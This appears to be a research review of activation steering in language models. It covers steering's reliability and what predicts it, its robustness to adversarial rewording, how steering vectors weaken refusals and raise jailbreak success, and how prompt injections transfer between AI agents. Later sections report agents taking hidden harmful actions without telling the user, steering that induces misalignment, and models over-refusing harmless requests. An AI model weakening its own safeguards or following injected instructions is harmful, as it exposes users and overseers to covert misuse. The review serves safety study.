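Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) ran the first large test of steering's reliability in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*. They tested Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen 1.5 14B Chat on 40 sets of multiple-choice questions, most of them about one behaviour each. In one set, the model chooses between a small reward now and a larger one later. They steered with a difference of means at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a straight line to the logit differences. The slope of this line is their measure of steerability. If it is negative, steering has the opposite of its intended effect.

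In several datasets, steering moved almost half of the inputs the wrong way, about as many as one would expect from a vector unrelated to the behaviour. Question format explained part of the variation. Some behaviours were easier to steer when the desired answer was labelled "A" and others when it was "B", although the training data used both labels equally often.

Largely the same datasets were easy to steer in both models, so Tan and colleagues conclude that steerability is mostly a property of the dataset. This is narrower than claiming that steerability is a property of the behaviour, since different questions about the same behaviour might give a different result.

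### Traits, identities and writing styles

In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) compared steering across 50 behaviours of five types in Llama 3.1 8B. They steered at layer 15, and GPT-4.1 scored how strongly each answer showed the behaviour, from 0 to 100. For comparison, they also prompted the model to take on the same role.

| Type of behaviour | Example | Steering | Prompting |
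|---|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | Extraversion | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behaviours | Deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Persona archetypes | Pirate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures | Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Results varied widely for the fifth type, style and format rules. Steering produced double spacing but was often worse than prompting at producing capital letters.

The model has the knowledge needed to imitate a particular person, because it scored 89.1 when prompted. The steering vector apparently failed to make the model use that knowledge, at least at layer 15, the only layer tested. Bas and Novak suggest a different explanation, that steering can change a model's dispositions but cannot supply the knowledge.

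The scores also leave out relevance and coherence, which were much lower with steering than with prompting. Steered answers averaged 44.0 for relevance and 49.3 for coherence, compared with at least 78 and about 88 for prompting. The order of the categories is also less certain than it appears in the table. In the paper's sweep over steering strengths, persona archetypes and style rules reached the highest scores, while personality traits and misaligned behaviours peaked lower. Public figures came last in both comparisons.

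In *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026) tested 36 writing-style preferences in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama3.1-8B-Instruct, choosing the layer and strength separately for each preference. Six preferences were among the ten most steerable in both models: bullet points, step-by-step structure, formal tone, informal tone, rhetorical questions and capitals for emphasis. Another six were among the ten least steerable in both: rhyme, screenplays, tweets, question-and-answer format, conditional sentences and third-person narration. If the two models' rankings were unrelated, their top tens would share six or more preferences only about 1% of the time.

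Two exceptions were emojis, which worked well only in Qwen, and onomatopoeia, which worked well only in Llama. The ranking also depended on the writing task. When Subbiah and colleagues moved from short general questions to summaries and emails, the tweet style became much stronger in both models, while second-person narration and headers became weaker. Different language models graded the two kinds of task, which may account for some of the change.

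In both studies, steering works best for qualities that can affect a whole answer, such as personality or tone. It works less well when the model has to produce particular content or put something in a particular place, such as a rhyme at the end of a line. Their results differ on capitals, though using capitals for emphasis is easier than writing everything in them. Formatting rules therefore vary in difficulty, and an average for the whole category is a poor guide to any one rule.

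### Honesty about reasoning

A model that reasons in writing may use a hint without mentioning it, which makes its reasoning a poor guide to how it reached the answer. Nguyen, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, tested whether steering makes models admit to using hints. They gave models multiple-choice questions with hints that pointed to wrong answers. The hints included a claim that a Stanford professor favoured the answer, hidden metadata, a clue about the grader and an unethical tip.

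Gemma-3 12B was the only one of three models in which steering reliably increased the share of answers that mentioned the hint. With the professor hint, the share rose by 26 percentage points on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and by 10 on BBH, a set of reasoning problems. Averaged over all four hints, it rose by 7 points on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. The share changed little overall in Gemma-3 4B and Qwen-3.5 9B.

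The averages again hide changes in both directions. For the professor hint on GPQA, steering made Gemma-3 12B start mentioning the hint in 22% of cases and stop mentioning it in 16%, a net gain of 6 points.

With steering, the model chose the hinted answer on MMLU about as often as before (35% of the time, up from 32%), but the share of those answers that did not mention the hint fell from 31% to 5%. This suggests that the increase in mentions is an improvement, and not just a result of steering drawing the model's attention to the hint.

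Nguyen and colleagues also applied vectors built from one hint or dataset to another. The effect depended mostly on the target hint or dataset, and much less on the source. This fits Tan and colleagues' finding that steerability is mostly a property of the dataset. But Nguyen and colleagues chose the steering layer separately for each setting, so differences between datasets may be partly due to differences between layers. They also relied on a single automatic grader, which they did not check against human ratings.

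These results show that a single concept can range from hardly steerable to very steerable, depending on the model and the questions. The studies measured different things, so their results can't be used to compare how steerable honesty is with how steerable tone or personality is.

### Agreement and separation in the training examples

Testing every concept in every model takes a lot of compute, so researchers have looked for ways to predict whether a steering vector will work. Braun proposed two predictors, both computed from the activations used to build the vector.

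The first is directional agreement. Each pair of training examples gives a difference Δᵢ between the activation for the desired answer and the activation for the opposite answer. The steering vector s is the average of these differences. Directional agreement is the average cosine similarity between the individual differences and s:

agreement = (1/n) Σ cos(Δᵢ, s)

If two pairs give the differences (3, 1) and (3, −1), their average is (3, 0) and the agreement is 0.95. If the differences are (1, 3) and (1, −3), the average is (1, 0) and the agreement is 0.32, so the steering vector describes neither pair well.

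Braun's other predictor is how well the steering direction separates the two classes of examples. Projecting each activation onto that direction gives one number per example, and the separation is

d′ = |μ₊ − μ₋| / √(½(σ₊² + σ₋²))

where μ₊ and μ₋ are the averages for the two classes and σ₊ and σ₋ are their standard deviations. If the averages are 1 and −1 and both standard deviations are 0.5, d′ is 4. If both standard deviations are 2, d′ is 1, and the classes overlap heavily.

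Braun tested these predictors on 36 multiple-choice datasets in Llama 2 7B Chat. Steering moved about a third of all inputs the wrong way, and the share ranged from 3% to 50% across datasets. Datasets with higher agreement or separation had larger average effects and fewer inputs that moved the wrong way. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) present the same two predictors in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* and caution that the evidence comes from multiple-choice questions on one model.

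Part of the link between agreement and effect size is arithmetic, because averaging differences that disagree produces a shorter vector. In the example, all four differences have a length of about 3.2, but the first steering vector has length 3 and the second has length 1. Braun mostly applied the vectors at their original length, so low agreement also meant weaker steering. Weaker steering would not by itself explain why more inputs moved the wrong way, so that result is better evidence for the predictor than the effect size is.

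Agreement between training pairs is also misleading when the training prompts differ in format. When Braun added instructions to show or avoid the behaviour, agreement rose but the vectors did not clearly improve. This is probably because the same instruction adds a similar change to every difference, even if that change has little to do with the behaviour.

Bas and Novak found no relationship between separation and success across their 50 behaviours (r = −0.045), but they did not divide separation by the spread within each class, so their result may not contradict Braun's. For example, two classes with averages 10 units apart and a standard deviation of 10 have a d′ of 1, while two classes with averages 2 units apart and a standard deviation of 0.5 have a d′ of 4. Bas and Novak also describe their measure inconsistently, in one place as a difference in activations and in another as a difference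 in how strongly the training texts show the trait. They scored written answers, so it is also possible that Braun's predictors do not extend beyond multiple choice.

### Detectable but not steerable

In AxBench, linear probes detected concepts well but steered poorly. A simplified example shows how this can happen. Suppose each activation consists of two numbers. Texts about Asia give (1, 0) and texts about Europe give (−1, 0). Texts about ancient things give (0, 1) and texts about modern things give (0, −1). A classifier can perfectly separate Asia from Europe and ancient from modern.

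Now suppose the next word depends on these scores:

- "Asia" minus "Europe" = 2 × the first number
- "ancient" minus "modern" = 0.02 × the second number

Adding the steering vector (2, 0) to a text about Europe changes the first score difference from −2 to 2. If the model chooses only between these two words, the probability of "Asia" rises from 12% to 88%. Adding (0, 2) to a text about modern things changes the second score difference from −0.02 to 0.02, so the probability of "ancient" rises only from 49.5% to 50.5%. The two concepts are equally detectable, but the model's output hardly depends on the direction that represents age.

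Billa proposed a way to tell such concepts apart, called linear accessibility. Like DoLa, it applies the model's output layer to the activation at an earlier layer. It then checks whether the correct word gets the highest score:

accessibility at layer ℓ = share of prompts for which the correct word scores highest at layer ℓ

Billa compared the highest accessibility at any layer with the largest change in probability that steering produced. The rank correlation between the two, across 23 or 24 pairs of concepts, was 0.86 to 0.91 in five models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. In the Pythia size series, the correlation rose from 0.42 in the smallest model to 0.86 in the two largest. The table gives examples from Gemma-2-2B.

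| Pair of concepts | Highest accessibility | Largest change in probability |
|---|---|---|
| Europe / Asia | 0.411 | +0.198 |
| Metal / wood | 0.375 | +0.167 |
| Even / odd | 0.265 | +0.006 |
| Solid / liquid | 0.210 | +0.146 |
| Positive / negative | 0.131 | +0.019 |
| Wet / dry | 0.017 | +0.007 |
| Ancient / modern | 0.000 | 0.000 |

Even and odd numbers are an exception. The model often represented the right word at an intermediate layer, but the steering vector did not point towards it. When Billa passed the vector through the output layer, more than 13,000 tokens scored higher than "odd".

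Accessibility also identified useful layers better than a trained classifier did. In Gemma-2-2B, classifiers were more than 93% accurate at every layer, but steering at early layers had no effect. For sequences such as days of the week, steering at the classifier's most accurate layer raised the target's probability by 0.004, compared with 0.350 at the best layer. In a further test, steering from London to Paris did nothing at the middle layer but worked at layer 22 of 26. Bas and Novak's result for public figures therefore calls for caution, because they steered Llama near its middle layer.

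### How unsteerable concepts can inflate the correlation

Accessibility can have a high overall correlation with steering effect and still fail to rank the concepts that do respond to steering. Suppose ten concepts have zero accessibility and zero steering effect. Another ten have some of both, but the two measures are unrelated within this second group. The rank correlation across all 20 concepts would still be about 0.86, because both measures separate the same ten concepts from the rest. Accessibility would then be useful for ruling out concepts that don't respond to steering, but not for choosing among the others.

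Billa checked for this by repeating the analysis with only the concepts whose accessibility was above 0.1.

| Model | All pairs | Accessibility above 0.1 | Pairs remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.86 | 0.50 | 9 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.86 | 0.52 | 12 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.86 | 0.93 | 10 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.90 | 0.86 | 13 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.91 | 0.84 | 14 |

The correlation remained high in three models. It fell to about 0.5 in Pythia and Gemma, a correlation that could easily be chance with so few concepts. The smallest of the five models, Qwen2.5-1.5B, had the highest correlation, although Billa describes the result as moderate in smaller models and strong in larger ones.

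The concepts also had to be similar in form, with two possible one-word answers for each pair and the same kinds of prompt. When Billa compared tasks with different formats and numbers of answers, such as arithmetic and geography, the correlation across concepts was only 0.18 and not significant. A personality trait has no single correct next word, so the measure would need adapting for most of Bas and Novak's behaviours.

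Within these limits, accessibility in one model may help predict which concepts can be steered in another. Accessibility in Qwen2.5-1.5B had a correlation of 0.85 with the steering effect in Llama-3.1-8B, so a developer could screen concepts on a small model before testing a larger one from another company. Unsteerable concepts probably inflate this correlation too, but that matters less if the developer only wants to rule those concepts out.

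### One direction, four tasks

Hewitt used gradient descent to train one steering vector for four tasks, such as writing with negative sentiment, and each of four strengths produced only its own task. This is a counterexample to the assumption behind all these predictors that a concept is a direction, because steering further along a direction should then give more of the same concept.

Ordinary network components can respond to strength in this way. Suppose x is the distance along the steering direction, and a later layer computes

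max(0, x − 1) − 2 × max(0, x − 2) + max(0, x − 3)

This is 1 when x is 2, and 0 when x is 4. A similar unit shifted by 2 would be 0 when x is 2, and 1 when x is 4. If the two units trigger different behaviours, doubling the strength replaces one behaviour with the other. This only illustrates how it could happen, since Hewitt's experiment does not depend on any particular mechanism.

One objection is that the vector was trained to behave strangely, while a difference of means comes from activations on real texts. Hewitt replies that nobody has given a good definition of a "natural" steering vector, and that vectors trained by gradient descent often steer better than differences of means. He also accepts that some directions may be linear. The experiment shows that a direction need not represent a single concept, but it doesn't measure how often an ordinary steering vector's meaning changes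 with its strength.

Cosine similarity can't show whether two steering interventions do the same thing unless their strengths are also comparable. Hewitt's four interventions have the same direction, so the cosine between any two is 1, yet they produce different behaviours.

Shukla, in *Behavior Is Not Representation*, found more evidence that a vector can steer a behaviour without matching the model's concept of it. The study decomposed steering vectors for 950 concepts in Gemma-2-2B-IT into SAE features. The feature for the intended concept ranked in the top 20 at most 0.4% of the time, no better than chance. SAE features are themselves unreliable, so this result may be due as much to the SAE as to the vectors. Gao (2026), in *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for LLM Steering*, proposes that success also depends on the input's position in a plane perpendicular to the main steering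 axis, which would explain why the same vector works on some inputs and fails on others.

### Combining several vectors

Adding two steering vectors doesn't always combine their effects, as it should if directions behaved like independent concepts. In that case, adding a vector for formality to one for brevity would make the text both formal and brief. Hewitt also trained two vectors that each steered towards their own task, but whose sum steered towards an unrelated third task.

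Ordinary vectors tend to fail less dramatically when combined. Subbiah and colleagues compared four methods:

- **Orthogonalised:** remove from the second vector the part that lies along the first, then add them.
- **Different layers:** apply each vector at its own layer.
- **Tuned mean:** multiply each vector by the strength that worked best for it alone, then take the average.
- **Unit norm:** scale each vector to length 1, take the average and multiply by a common strength α.

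The table shows the results for two traits at once. Changes are in points on a 100-point scale, relative to steering for one trait.

| Method | Qwen, trait expression | Qwen, coherence | Llama, trait expression | Llama, coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orthogonalised | −28.5 | 36.8 | −15.7 | 56.0 |
| Different layers | −26.6 | 40.5 | −18.9 | 47.7 |
| Tuned mean | −29.9 | 47.9 | −19.9 | 65.0 |
| Unit norm, layer 16 | −40.1 | 97.0 | −25.7 | 94.5 |
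| Unit norm, layer 20 | −20.1 | 75.9 | −22.7 | 87.6 |

Every method lost at least 15 points of trait expression. Only the unit-norm methods kept coherence above 75, the study's threshold for single vectors, in both models.

Averaging explains some of the loss, because the unit-norm method gives each of two vectors a strength of α/2 and each of four a strength of α/4. As expected, traits became weaker and the text more coherent as the number of vectors grew. But applying the vectors at different layers also weakened the traits, even though each vector kept its full strength, so averaging can't be the whole explanation. Overlap between the vectors may not be the whole explanation either, since orthogonalising them did not prevent the loss. However, this test is incomplete because the method orthogonalised only vectors that worked best at the same layer.

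When steering four traits at once in summaries and emails, most methods produced no measurable expression of the traits or even the opposite of what was intended. Subbiah and colleagues suggest raising α as more vectors are added. The right value would also depend on the model, since their starting value at layer 20 was 58 for Qwen and 8 for Llama.

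## Does steering survive reworded inputs, and does it weaken a model's safeguards?

Rewording a question can weaken or reverse the effect of a steering vector, at least when a program searches for the most damaging wording. Steering can also weaken a model's safeguards. Vectors for behaviours that seem to have little to do with safety have made models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families easier to jailbreak.

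### Searching for wordings that defeat steering

In *Adversarial Robustness of Activation Steering in Large Language Models*, Le and Le (2026) steered five models with 1.5 to 30 billion parameters towards six personas, such as conscientiousness and following a religion. They tested each persona with 100 yes-or-no questions. They computed the vectors in four ways: a difference of means, the main axis of variation in the activations (PCA), a linear probe, and ODESteer, which adjusts the steering to each input.

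Three existing programs then reworded the questions. TextFooler replaces words with synonyms, TextBugger changes individual characters as well as words, and BERT-Attack uses a small language model to suggest words that fit the context. Each program finds the words that most affect the steered answer and changes them to make that answer less likely, using an automatic measure to keep the meaning similar. It stops when the probability of the steered answer falls below 30%.

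The results therefore describe a worst case. A typing error changes a letter by accident, not one chosen to do the most damage. Le and Le did not test random rewordings, which would show how well steering works for ordinary users. They also ran a new search for each model, so they did not test whether a wording that defeats steering in one model also defeats it in another.

Le and Le measure the direction and strength of steering separately. Both measures use the gain from steering, which is the logit difference with steering minus the logit difference without it, for the same wording. Suppose the logit difference for the original question is 1 without steering and 2 with it. The gain is 1, and the steered model gives the intended answer with 88% probability. An attack then finds a wording with a steered logit difference of −1, which lowers the probability to 27%. The attack's effect on steering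 depends on the unsteered logit difference for the new wording.

| Unsteered | Steered | Gain | Direction | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2.0 | −1 | 1.0 | Right | Unchanged |
| −1.3 | −1 | 0.3 | Right | Weaker |
| −0.5 | −1 | −0.5 | Wrong | Weaker |

The attack succeeds in all three cases, but in the first, steering works as well as before. A high attack success rate is therefore weak evidence that steering is fragile. In Qwen3-30B, for example, rewording cut the average probability of the conscientious answer from 93% to 14% under difference-of-means steering. But the probability was already 94% without steering, so the attack mostly overturned the model's own answers. Le and Le used a raw steering strength of 1 for all the added vectors, which may have been too weak for this model. They did not run the search against unsteered models, which may fail just as badly.

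The gain is better evidence because it compares the steered and unsteered model on the same wording. The table averages the results over the 24 combinations of method and persona for each model.

| Model | Fall in the share of inputs steered the right way | Share of inputs on which steering became weaker |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 2 points | 59% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 14 points | 85% |
| Qwen3-4B | 12 points | 47% |
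| Qwen3-14B | 33 points | 80% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 10 points | 57% |

Rewording the input weakened steering in almost every case for Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-14B. In Qwen3-4B, steering became stronger about as often as it became weaker, as would be expected if rewording changed the gain at random. Le and Le's conclusion that strength falls in almost every case therefore fits only the first two models.

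The share of inputs that the vector pushed the right way fell most in Qwen3-14B. The abstract gives a maximum fall of 64%, but the full results include one of 65 percentage points, from 93% to 28%. In many other cases, the vector pushed only half of the inputs the right way even before rewording. This may be because it made "yes" more likely whatever the question was, which would be right about half of the time. Rewording could then reduce the share only a little further.

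Neither measure rises or falls steadily with size. The comparison between families is very limited because Llama-3.2-3B is the only model that is not a Qwen. Steering weakened much more often in Llama-3.2-3B than in the similarly sized Qwen3-4B, so family may matter more than size. The largest model is also the only mixture-of-experts model, which makes it impossible to separate the effects of its size and architecture.

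### Choosing a layer from reworded text

Rewording the training questions can also change which layer looks best for steering. Le and Le chose layers with LayerNavigator, which scores each layer on measures closely related to Braun's two predictors, separation and directional agreement. After rewording, the highest-scoring layer moved by up to 17 positions according to the abstract, and by up to 21 in the full results.

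The tool's choice can shift by many layers with little effect on steering. For example, if layer 10 scores 1.00 and layer 27 scores 0.99, a tiny change in the scores can move the choice by 17 layers. Le and Le therefore also tried every layer and measured how far the tool's choice was from the best one. Rewording increased this distance in 23 of 24 combinations of method and persona in Qwen3-14B, but in only 8 in Qwen3-4B. In Qwen3-30B, the tool sometimes chose a layer more than 20 away from the best one even with the original text.

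Computing the vectors from reworded questions partly restored the steering effect. Difference-of-means and PCA vectors worked better on reworded test questions, mainly in the medium and large models, and usually worked about as well as before on the original ones. Probe vectors improved less, and ODESteer hardly improved at all. LayerNavigator often failed to find the layer where the new vectors worked best, so a user who relied on it would miss much of the benefit. The reworded test questions appear to be the ones chosen to make the original vectors fail, so a new search targeting the recomputed vectors might find questions that make them fail too.

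### Steering and jailbreaks

In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) report the main audit of steering's effect on safeguards. They steered six models from three families with difference-of-means vectors for nine behaviours, including sycophancy, openness and self-awareness. They then gave the steered models 100 harmful requests, first plain and then with each of two simple attack templates.

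On plain requests, steering usually changed the attack success rate by less than 15 percentage points. With the templates, it often raised the rate by more than 30 points, and the largest changes were an increase of 57 and a decrease of 50. Steering towards sycophancy or openness generally made attacks more successful. Steering towards coordinating with other AIs or opposing LGBTQ rights made them less successful. Steering towards opposing LGBTQ rights also made the model refuse many more harmless requests. Reversing the sign of a vector roughly reversed its effect.

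The table shows the average size of the change, in percentage points, over all behaviours and steering strengths. Increases and decreases both count as positive. The last column is about a test of the cause.

| Model | Plain requests | First template | Second template | Reduction after removing the refusal component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 3.7 | 1.4 | 3.3 | 11% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 2.9 | 13.5 | 8.2 | 20% |
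| Qwen2.5 14B | 3.3 | 20.6 | 15.6 | 20% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 2.2 | 12.7 | 17.9 | 19% |
| Llama 2 7B | 1.5 | 2.8 | 4.9 | 25% |
| Gemma 7B | 4.2 | 5.6 | 4.3 | 15% |

Li and colleagues conclude that larger models are more sensitive. Among the Qwen models, this is true with the second template. With the first, the effect peaked at 14 billion parameters, and on plain requests it was smallest in the largest of the four models. The effect also varied by model family. With the first template, the average change in the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model was almost five times that in the Llama model of the same size.

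Standard ability tests would mostly miss these changes. Steering usually changed accuracy on two general knowledge benchmarks by less than 5 points, and by 12 at most.

### Overlap with the refusal direction

Li and colleagues attribute the changes to overlap between the steering vectors and the direction that governs refusal. To find this direction, they computed the difference in mean activations between harmful and harmless requests at many layers, then chose the candidate that best controlled refusals without disturbing other answers. If a steering vector points partly away from the refusal direction, adding it should make the model less likely to refuse.

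For each behaviour, they measured how quickly the attack success rate rose with steering strength and compared this with the steering vector's cosine similarity to the refusal direction. With the first template, the correlation was between −0.92 and −0.95 in five of the six models. In Qwen 3B it was 0.15, but that model showed the expected negative correlation on plain requests (−0.82) and with the second template (−0.94). Each correlation is based on only nine behaviours, but the pattern recurs across models and types of request.

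The relation also looks steeper in larger models. With the first template, a cosine similarity 0.1 lower went with 4 more points of attack success per unit of steering strength in Llama 7B, and 19 more in Qwen 32B. However, cosine similarity ignores the length of the vectors. If the vectors are longer in larger models, the same cosine and multiplier give a stronger push away from refusal. There is some reason to suspect they are longer, because a later study by two of the same researchers used weaker multipliers for training on Qwen 14B to account for its larger activations.

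To test whether the overlap causes the harm or only correlates with it, Li and colleagues also removed the part of each steering vector that lies along the refusal direction. This reduced the average change in attack success by 11–25%, so the overlap has a causal effect, but most of the change remained without it.

Li and colleagues suggest two explanations. Refusal may depend on several directions, or later layers may turn the remaining part of the vector into a push against refusal. The correlation could still be high in either case, because vectors that point away from the measured direction may also tend to point away from the others.

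The results show that one behaviour can affect another through overlapping directions, but some of the overlap probably reflects related meanings rather than interference between unrelated concepts. For example, a vector for sycophancy unsurprisingly points away from refusal.

### Learning which direction to remove

If refusal depends on more than the standard direction, removing a better-chosen direction from the steering vector should work better. Li and Kasneci (2026) trained such a direction in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?* Removing it is meant to restore refusals of harmful requests while limiting both changes to the intended behaviour and refusals of harmless requests.

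The table shows the average attack success rate for three behaviours, using plain requests and six kinds of attack.

| Model | No steering | Original vector | Standard refusal direction removed | Learned direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.5% | 35.0% | 33.6% | 15.7% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 9.0% | 26.8% | 18.8% | 7.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.5% | 12.5% | 10.8% | 2.3% |

The corrected vectors kept 88–113% of the original steering effect on average. They also resisted three kinds of attack that the training had not included. The main drawback was that Llama refused borderline but harmless requests more often than with the original vectors, by up to about 4 points.

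This shows that safer steering is possible, but the method may do more than remove something harmful, because subtracting a component can also add a push towards refusal. For example, suppose a positive first coordinate pushes towards refusal and the steering vector is (0, 1), which has no effect on refusal. Removing its component along (−0.6, 0.8) leaves (0.48, 0.36), which pushes towards refusal. This may have happened in the two Qwen models, which became harder to attack than they were without steering.

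In Llama-3.1-8B, several attacks became more successful whichever way Li and Kasneci steered. This is also hard to explain by overlap with a single direction, because if steering one way weakens refusal, steering the opposite way should strengthen it.

### Reducing unnecessary refusals

Some developers want to reduce refusals because models often reject harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to make a realistic prop knife for a play. In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé tested whether steering can correct this over-refusal without weakening real safeguards. They compared five methods on four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, checking the models' general abilities and their responses to harmful requests with and without jailbreak text.

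With difference-of-means steering, Llama-3.1-8B answered 92% of harmless requests that sound suspicious, up from 84%. Its rate of safe responses to plain harmful requests fell only from 97% to 93%, but with jailbreak text it fell from 55% to 27%. Safety under jailbreaks fell by 5 to 30 percentage points in all 20 combinations of model and method. These figures are for versions of the methods meant to preserve refusals of harmful requests.

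Part of the contrast comes from how Goyal and Daumé tuned the steering strength. They chose values that made models answer more harmless requests while still refusing plain harmful ones. They did not use jailbreaks to choose these values, so the tuning did not guard against making models more vulnerable to them.

One of the five methods removes any overlap between the direction for false refusals and the direction for justified ones. Safety under jailbreaks still fell by 9 to 25 points with this method, which is further evidence that removing a single overlap is not enough. Goyal and Daumé propose that jailbreak text makes the activations for a harmful request resemble those for a harmless one. Steering that makes the model more willing to answer harmless requests would then also make it more willing to answer the disguised request.

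Xiong, He and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Externalities*, found a similar problem with two vectors computed only from harmless data. One made models more compliant, and the other made them answer in JSON, a data format. Each made three models from the Llama and Gemma families easier to jailbreak. This is unsurprising for the compliance vector, which is the reverse of a refusal vector, but the JSON vector has no obvious connection with safety.

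Xiong and colleagues suggest that both vectors change the first few words of the answer. A refusal usually begins with an apology or a statement that the model cannot help. If steering makes the model begin with a data structure instead, the model is more likely to continue with the harmful answer. This explanation and overlap can also both be true, because a vector that overlaps with the refusal direction would make refusal openings less likely.

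### Side effects on other behaviours

Steering can also accidentally change behaviours other than refusal. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* computed steering vectors by subtracting a base model's activations from those of a finetuned version. Steering with these vectors produced misaligned behaviour on unrelated tasks in several model families and sizes.

The broadest study of side effects is by Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *SteeringSafety*. They steered Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B towards answering harmful requests, away from false statements or away from bias, using five methods. They then measured the effects on 17 datasets. Their measure of side effects, called entanglement, is

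entanglement = √((1/n) Σ Δᵢ²)

where n is the number of datasets outside the steering target and Δᵢ is the change on dataset i. If one of four scores changes by 10 points and the others stay the same, entanglement is √(100/4) = 5. It is also 5 if all four change by 5 points. Improvements count as much as harms, so a high value means that steering was imprecise, but not necessarily that it made the model less safe.

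Moral and political judgements and social behaviours, such as sycophancy and trying to prolong a conversation, changed the most, while reasoning hardly changed. The direction of a side effect could also differ between models. Steering to reduce statements that contradict a given text moved Gemma's political answers to the left and Llama's to the right, so a safety check on one model would have been misleading about the other.

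Conditional steering, which applies the vector only to inputs that seem relevant, often reduced the side effects but did not always prevent serious ones. When Siu and colleagues used it to reduce the same kind of false statement in Llama, the model became more biased and more likely to answer harmful requests.

Siu and colleagues also repeated the tests on Qwen-2.5 models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. As in the 7-billion-parameter model, steering towards answering harmful requests affected social behaviours the most. Testing a small model may therefore help a developer decide which side effects to look for in a larger model from the same family, but the developer would still need to measure how large those effects are in the larger model.

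## Do prompt injections that work on one model work on others?

Prompt injections often work unchanged on other models. Those that succeed against a robust model usually work on weaker ones, but those that succeed against a weak model rarely work on the most robust models. Much of this asymmetry could arise even if the models had little in common internally.

### Replaying attacks from a public competition

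The largest test used attacks from a public competition run by the security company Gray Swan with government institutes and several AI developers. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes 41 scenarios in which an agent (a model that can take actions, such as sending emails or editing code) reads text that an attacker controls. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent took a specified harmful action and gave the user no sign of it in its reply. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded.

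To measure transfer, Dziemian and colleagues took up to nine successful attacks for each combination of model and scenario, 2,679 in total, and ran them on all 13 models and two others. The table shows how often attacks that succeeded against one model also worked on the others.

| Model the attacks had beaten | Number of attacks | Success on Claude Opus 4.5 | Success on other models |
|---|---|---|---|
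| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44 | – | 44–81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 150 | Over 10% | Up to 69% |
| GPT-5.1, GPT-5 and Grok 4 | 454 | 1–5% | Over 10% on every model |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 276 | 0% | 1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, 25–64% on more vulnerable models |

Fewer than 2% of the attacks that had succeeded against other models worked on Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust model in the competition. In the replay, about 67 of the 2,679 attacks (2.5%) worked on it. At least 22 of those had already succeeded against it, because at least half of the 44 attacks that had done so worked again.

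Dziemian and colleagues suggest that attacks that overcome strong safety training exploit more fundamental weaknesses in how models follow instructions. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, a post from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also suggests that models share such weaknesses.

The 44–81% range is imprecise because it comes from only 44 attacks. Even if the attacks were independent, a success rate of 44% would have a 95% confidence interval of roughly 29–59%. They probably aren't independent, because participants beat Opus in only 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main competition. If those scenarios are unusually easy to attack, injections in them will tend to work on every model.

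Participants could also see what worked on one model and adapt it for the next, so some attacks had in effect already transferred before the replay. One person, using a template that presented the task as a simulation, made 63 successful attacks across nine models and 21 scenarios. Dziemian and colleagues generally ran each attack only once per model, and attacks often failed when repeated on the model on which they had first succeeded. A transfer rate of 60% may therefore be close to the rate at which the same attacks succeed again on the original model.

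Zou reports in *Current State of AI Agent Security* that 15–50% of attacks from an earlier competition on the same platform also transferred between models.

### The same overlap counted in two directions

*It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (Korgul, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found a similar asymmetry outside a competition. The study combined 18 ordinary tasks on copies of popular websites with 35 injection templates and ran the resulting 630 tests on six models. An injection succeeded if the agent clicked a button or link that led to the attacker's site.

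Injections that worked on GPT-5 also worked on the other five models 82.5% of the time on average. For injections that worked on DeepSeek-R1, the average was 39.1%. Korgul and colleagues conclude that an attacker could develop injections against the most robust agent and expect them to work on less robust ones.

However, nobody developed these injections against GPT-5. Every model received the same 630 tests, and transfer here means only that two models failed the same test. GPT-5 failed 80 tests and DeepSeek-R1 failed 273, with 71 in common. Those 71 are 88.8% of GPT-5's failures but only 26.0% of DeepSeek-R1's. The percentages differ only because the two models failed different numbers of tests.

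The two models share 71 failures. If their failures were unrelated, we would expect about 80 × 273 / 630 ≈ 35. The real overlap is about twice that, so some tests are difficult for both models.

Part of the excess has a simple explanation. Buttons caused 77 of GPT-5's failures and 191 of DeepSeek-R1's. If half of the tests used buttons, as the alternating design suggests, the expected overlap within each format is

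77 × 191 / 315 + 3 × 82 / 315 ≈ 47

Buttons being more effective than links therefore explains about a third of the excess over chance. Differences between websites, tasks and templates may explain more of it.

Injections that work on one model can transfer well to others even if the first model is neither capable nor well defended. Llama 4 Maverick completed 22% of ordinary tasks, compared with 89% for GPT-5, and failed 17% of the injection tests. The injections that worked on it also worked on the other models about 70% of the time, a slightly higher rate than for injections that worked on Claude Sonnet 3.7. Llama may have avoided many injections because it was bad at using websites.

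### How selection can produce high transfer

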